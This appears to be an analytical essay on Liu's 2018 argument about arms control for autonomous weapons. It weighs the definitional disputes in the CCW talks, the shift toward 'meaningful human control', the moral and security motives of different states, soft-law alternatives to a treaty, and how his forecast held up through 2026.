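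Cyber arms control had stalled. Du's *美俄在网络军备控制上的共识与分歧* (2016), on negotiations between the United States and Russia, describes a tacit agreement that cyber operations were too useful militarily to give up. But the two countries disagreed about the purpose of any rules, with Washington arguing for freedom online and Moscow for control. Du thought the prospects were bleak. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Force for Cyber Anarchy or Cyber Order* reports suspicion within the Chinese military that the United States wanted rules to lock in its lead. Chinese military writers had even treated the Tallinn Manual, a NATO-backed study of how existing international law applies to cyberspace, as a sign of hostile intent.

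Discussing these technologies together has some advantages. They affect one another, so a rule about one can be useless if it ignores the rest. For instance, a promise not to attack nuclear command systems means little if it doesn't cover hacking. Wider talks also allow trades, since a country that is behind in cyber weapons but ahead in another technology might accept limits on that technology in return for limits on cyber weapons.

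However, Du's account suggests that the talks failed because the governments wanted to keep their weapons and distrusted each other, and putting several subjects on one agenda changes neither. It may make agreement harder, since a dispute over one technology could hold up progress on all the others. Definitions would also differ from field to field, as would verification, since inspectors can count missiles but not copies of a program.

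Talks on a single overlap between two fields look more achievable. The 2021 report on nuclear command is a good example because it deals with one danger that worries both countries. Lu Chuanying, who published in the same journal issue as Liu's 2017 article, was one of its Chinese authors. They worked with a team from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and consulted outside experts. The report was a project between research institutes and bound neither government, although Lu's centre in Shanghai says it serves China's top decision-makers on internet policy and diplomacy.

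## Arms control of autonomous weapons

In 2017 Liu proposed a single international dialogue on all the new military technologies. His 2018 article on one of them, *Autonomous Weapons in the Context of Global Security Governance*, was published in the Chinese journal 国际安全研究 (*Journal of International Security Studies*) as 全球安全治理视域下的自主武器军备控制. He concludes that states are unlikely to agree on binding limits and would do better to work on "soft law", meaning non-binding norms and declarations that guide governments. The article is his main statement on weapons that choose their own targets, since his only known later work on military AI is the 2019 chapter on cyber-deterrence.

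Governments mostly discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The talks began in 2014, and in 2016 the member states set up a group of governmental experts. Liu observes that this process has moved faster than arms control in other areas, but he is pessimistic. His abstract gives reasons on three levels: the concept, the values at stake and security.

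### What a treaty would ban

Liu argues that the object of control is conceptually vague. States disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, so they can't agree on what they would be giving up. Nishida Michiru, a Japanese diplomat, explains why this matters in his chapter of the SIPRI volume to which Liu also contributed. According to Saalman's summary, arms control works only if people can tell the controlled weapon from other weapons and check that states are complying. AI makes both hard because so much of it has civilian as well as military uses.

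The International Committee of the Red Cross (2016) proposed to the CCW that autonomous weapons be defined broadly, as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. This definition covers some weapons already in service. The Red Cross considered this an advantage because people could judge new technology against real examples, but it also gives governments that own such weapons a reason to object.

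At the other extreme, China's delegation in 2018 described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that operates without any human control, cannot be switched off, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways its makers did not expect. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban would barely restrict them. The dispute over definitions is therefore partly about interests, which makes Liu's conceptual level harder to separate from his security level than his scheme suggests.

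Since Liu wrote, the talks have moved from defining the weapon to defining the human role. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治*, studied this change through 21 interviews with members of national delegations and by sitting in on the expert group. They found that the experts had kept repeating the same arguments over words such as "autonomous" and "automated" until "human control" gave them something else to discuss. That term is also vague, but states with different positions could all use it. The United States at first preferred "human judgement" and held that no single standard would suit every situation.

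Frank Sauer, a German researcher who belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, builds his case for a treaty on the same idea. In *Stepping back from the brink*, he calls for a legally binding obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Such a rule would govern how people use weapons, so states wouldn't need to agree on a list of banned ones. This answers Liu's conceptual objection well but only partly, because states would still have to agree on what "meaningful" requires.

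### The moral case and who makes it

Liu thinks moral concern, especially about machines killing on their own, is the main force behind efforts to control these weapons. His NUDT colleagues Zhu Qichao and Long Kun see the same concern in the central question of Scharre's book, which is whether people should hand life-and-death decisions on the battlefield to machines.

Some developing countries oppose autonomous weapons however good the technology becomes. Better engineering might resolve other objections. Li Xiang, in Saalman's volume, asks whether an autonomous weapon could recognise an enemy who is surrendering and who would be responsible for the civilians it killed. He suggests technical standards for target recognition and precision, with restrictions on weapons that fail them, but this compromise would not satisfy anyone who objects to machines killing at all.

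But Liu may overstate the role of morality. By the end of 2022, a group of 13 countries and delegations, including Argentina, the Philippines, Nigeria and Palestine, was campaigning for a binding ban. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues find that such states also have practical reasons for wanting one. They are unlikely to catch up in military AI, and some fear that stronger states will test the weapons on other people's territory, as the United States, Britain and France did with nuclear weapons in the Pacific. More recently, a Russian general said in 2017 that his country had tested more than 200 weapons in Syria.

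These security motives make the campaign for a treaty look stronger than it would if it relied on moral outrage alone, but they give the campaigners little to bargain with. The weaker states would be giving up weapons they don't have, and some can barely take part in the talks. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues saw countries send a single delegate, an intern, or nobody.

The most encouraging precedent is the CCW's ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, which Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues say could be seen as a victory of moral politics over power politics. But they warn against reading too much into it, because the ban is narrow and leaves states free to use powerful lasers for other purposes, such as attacking satellites. They think a protocol on autonomous weapons is possible but doubt that it would impose strict human control.

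### Why the major powers hold back

On security, Liu argues that the major powers are less willing to seek substantial limits on autonomous weapons because other emerging technologies carry the same risks and the strategic incentives to develop and use these weapons remain high.

Autonomous weapons share some of their risks with other technologies. A government may worry that these weapons will speed up a crisis and leave its leaders no time to think, but cyberattacks and fast missiles can do that too. A government that gave up only autonomous weapons would lose their military benefits and still face much of the danger.

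The United States expects AI-enabled weapons to gather intelligence faster, strike more precisely and keep more of its soldiers alive. China also has an incentive to develop them. Elsa Kania's paper for Brookings (2020) describes Chinese work on autonomous weapons as building on existing strengths in drones and missiles, though she cautions that outsiders cannot easily judge how advanced the results are.

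Strong incentives to develop a weapon don't by themselves rule out a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union valued nuclear weapons highly and still agreed to limit them, because each feared what the other would do without limits. States have similar reasons to fear autonomous weapons. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues worry about "hyperwar", fighting too fast for people to follow, in which armies rush to deploy unreliable systems and commanders come to depend on a machine's advice. Governments that took these dangers seriously might prefer shared limits over an arms race.

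Checking compliance is the harder problem. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical and differ only in their software, which the owner can change after the inspectors leave. A state that suspects its rival will cheat has good reason to keep its own weapons, even if it would prefer a world without them. Adding this problem to Liu's argument makes its pessimism easier to defend.

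### Is soft law more feasible?

It is easier to get governments to sign something they can later ignore. But if the major powers reject a treaty because they want the weapons, they may also ignore any norm that would restrict those weapons.

Non-binding agreements have come faster than binding ones. The expert group agreed on guiding principles in 2019. In 2022 the United States and five allies proposed a set of "good practices", such as operator training and human oversight from development through use. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, count seven international initiatives on governing military AI. They find weaknesses and gaps but think the main principles are in place and will shape later rules. Non-binding principles can affect practice well before states sign a treaty, for instance if armies write them into their testing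 procedures.

Soft law is vulnerable because it depends on governments staying interested. The Biden administration put a lot of effort into international norms for military AI, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 largely sidestepped the subject, according to Breaking Defense's *To Compete with China on Military AI, U.S. Should Set the Standards* (2025). Governments can abandon treaties too, but they usually have to announce it and take the blame.

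Advocates of a treaty also doubt there is time to wait. In *Prospects for the global governance of autonomous weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023) compare American, Chinese and Russian practice and argue that, without legal rules, what armies do will determine what counts as acceptable. Armies reportedly already use loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target. Some of these may qualify as autonomous weapons, so soft law has to compete with practices that are already forming.

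Bode and colleagues want willing states to negotiate outside the CCW, where decisions need consensus and one government can block them. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions succeeded this way without the United States, Russia or China. Liu's argument is about what major powers will accept, so it does not rule out a treaty made without them. However, such a treaty would not bind the countries with the most advanced weapons, and its supporters have to hope that stigma will restrain those countries anyway.

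States could also combine targeted prohibitions with non-binding measures, as Chang proposes in *Taming the Terminator*. Nuclear weapons are a promising place to start because the leaders of China and the United States have already made a political commitment to keep them under human control. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang Tianjiao (2025) suggests building on this commitment. The two countries would first promise not to deploy nuclear-armed unmanned vehicles in places such as the Taiwan Strait, then bring in other states, and eventually discuss a treaty banning autonomous vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons. Jiang concedes that his proposals fall far short of verifiable assurances. Still, they avoid two of the obstacles Liu describes, because the weapon is fairly easy to define and both governments recognise the danger.

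### Liu among other Chinese writers

Liu wants China to take a more positive part in making non-binding norms, but other Chinese specialists have more confidence in the existing talks. In a 2020 article, Long and Xu Nengwu, another NUDT author, looked to the CCW for steady progress, and Li wants countries that are developing these weapons to keep working on regulation there. The CCW can produce guidelines as well as treaties, and issued some guidelines in 2019, so the three differ from Liu mainly over how far such talks are likely to get.

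Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) are less committed to any one approach in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe competing proposals to borrow from earlier arms control, ban lethal autonomous weapons outright, or regulate how the technology develops, and they expect none of these to dominate in the short term.

*China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) maps the wider Chinese debate using official, military and academic sources. It identifies three principles: ethics should rest on national sovereignty instead of universal rules, human control should be under the Party's leadership, and strategic ambiguity helps China balance international cooperation against national security. Liu's recommendation of soft law fits the third principle because it lets China take part without committing itself to much. However,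 his abstract mentions neither sovereign ethics nor the Party, and it treats moral concern about killing by machines as a real force in world politics. He therefore fits the pattern only loosely, and one article from 2018 is too little evidence that he represents it.

Liu would probably welcome how China's official position has developed. In a 2021 paper for the CCW, China called for accountability mechanisms and operator training. The State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) asks for a central UN role, rules based on "broad consensus" and a stronger voice for developing countries. Jiang reads this white paper as a sign that China will be more active on arms control for new technologies. These sources do not show that Liu influenced the policy.

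China also uses the moral argument against the United States. TRT World reported that in March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman, responding to accounts of American forces using AI against Venezuela and Iran, warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Liu had identified this objection as the main force behind arms control. China has large military AI programmes of its own, so it is hard to tell how much restraint the warning implies.

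### How the forecast has held up

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The head of the UN's disarmament research institute conceded in Beijing in 2026 that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic in the current political climate, the South China Morning Post reported. He added that countries broadly agreed on some core principles, including that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons and that people must keep control over the use of force.

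Liu's forecast was therefore right up to the middle of 2026, before the CCW's review conference that November. The major powers had shown little enthusiasm for a treaty when he made it, so the forecast was not especially daring. The conceptual problem also remained after the vocabulary changed. At a 2026 seminar held by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, participants were still discussing whether existing law can regulate military AI and what "meaningful human control" means.
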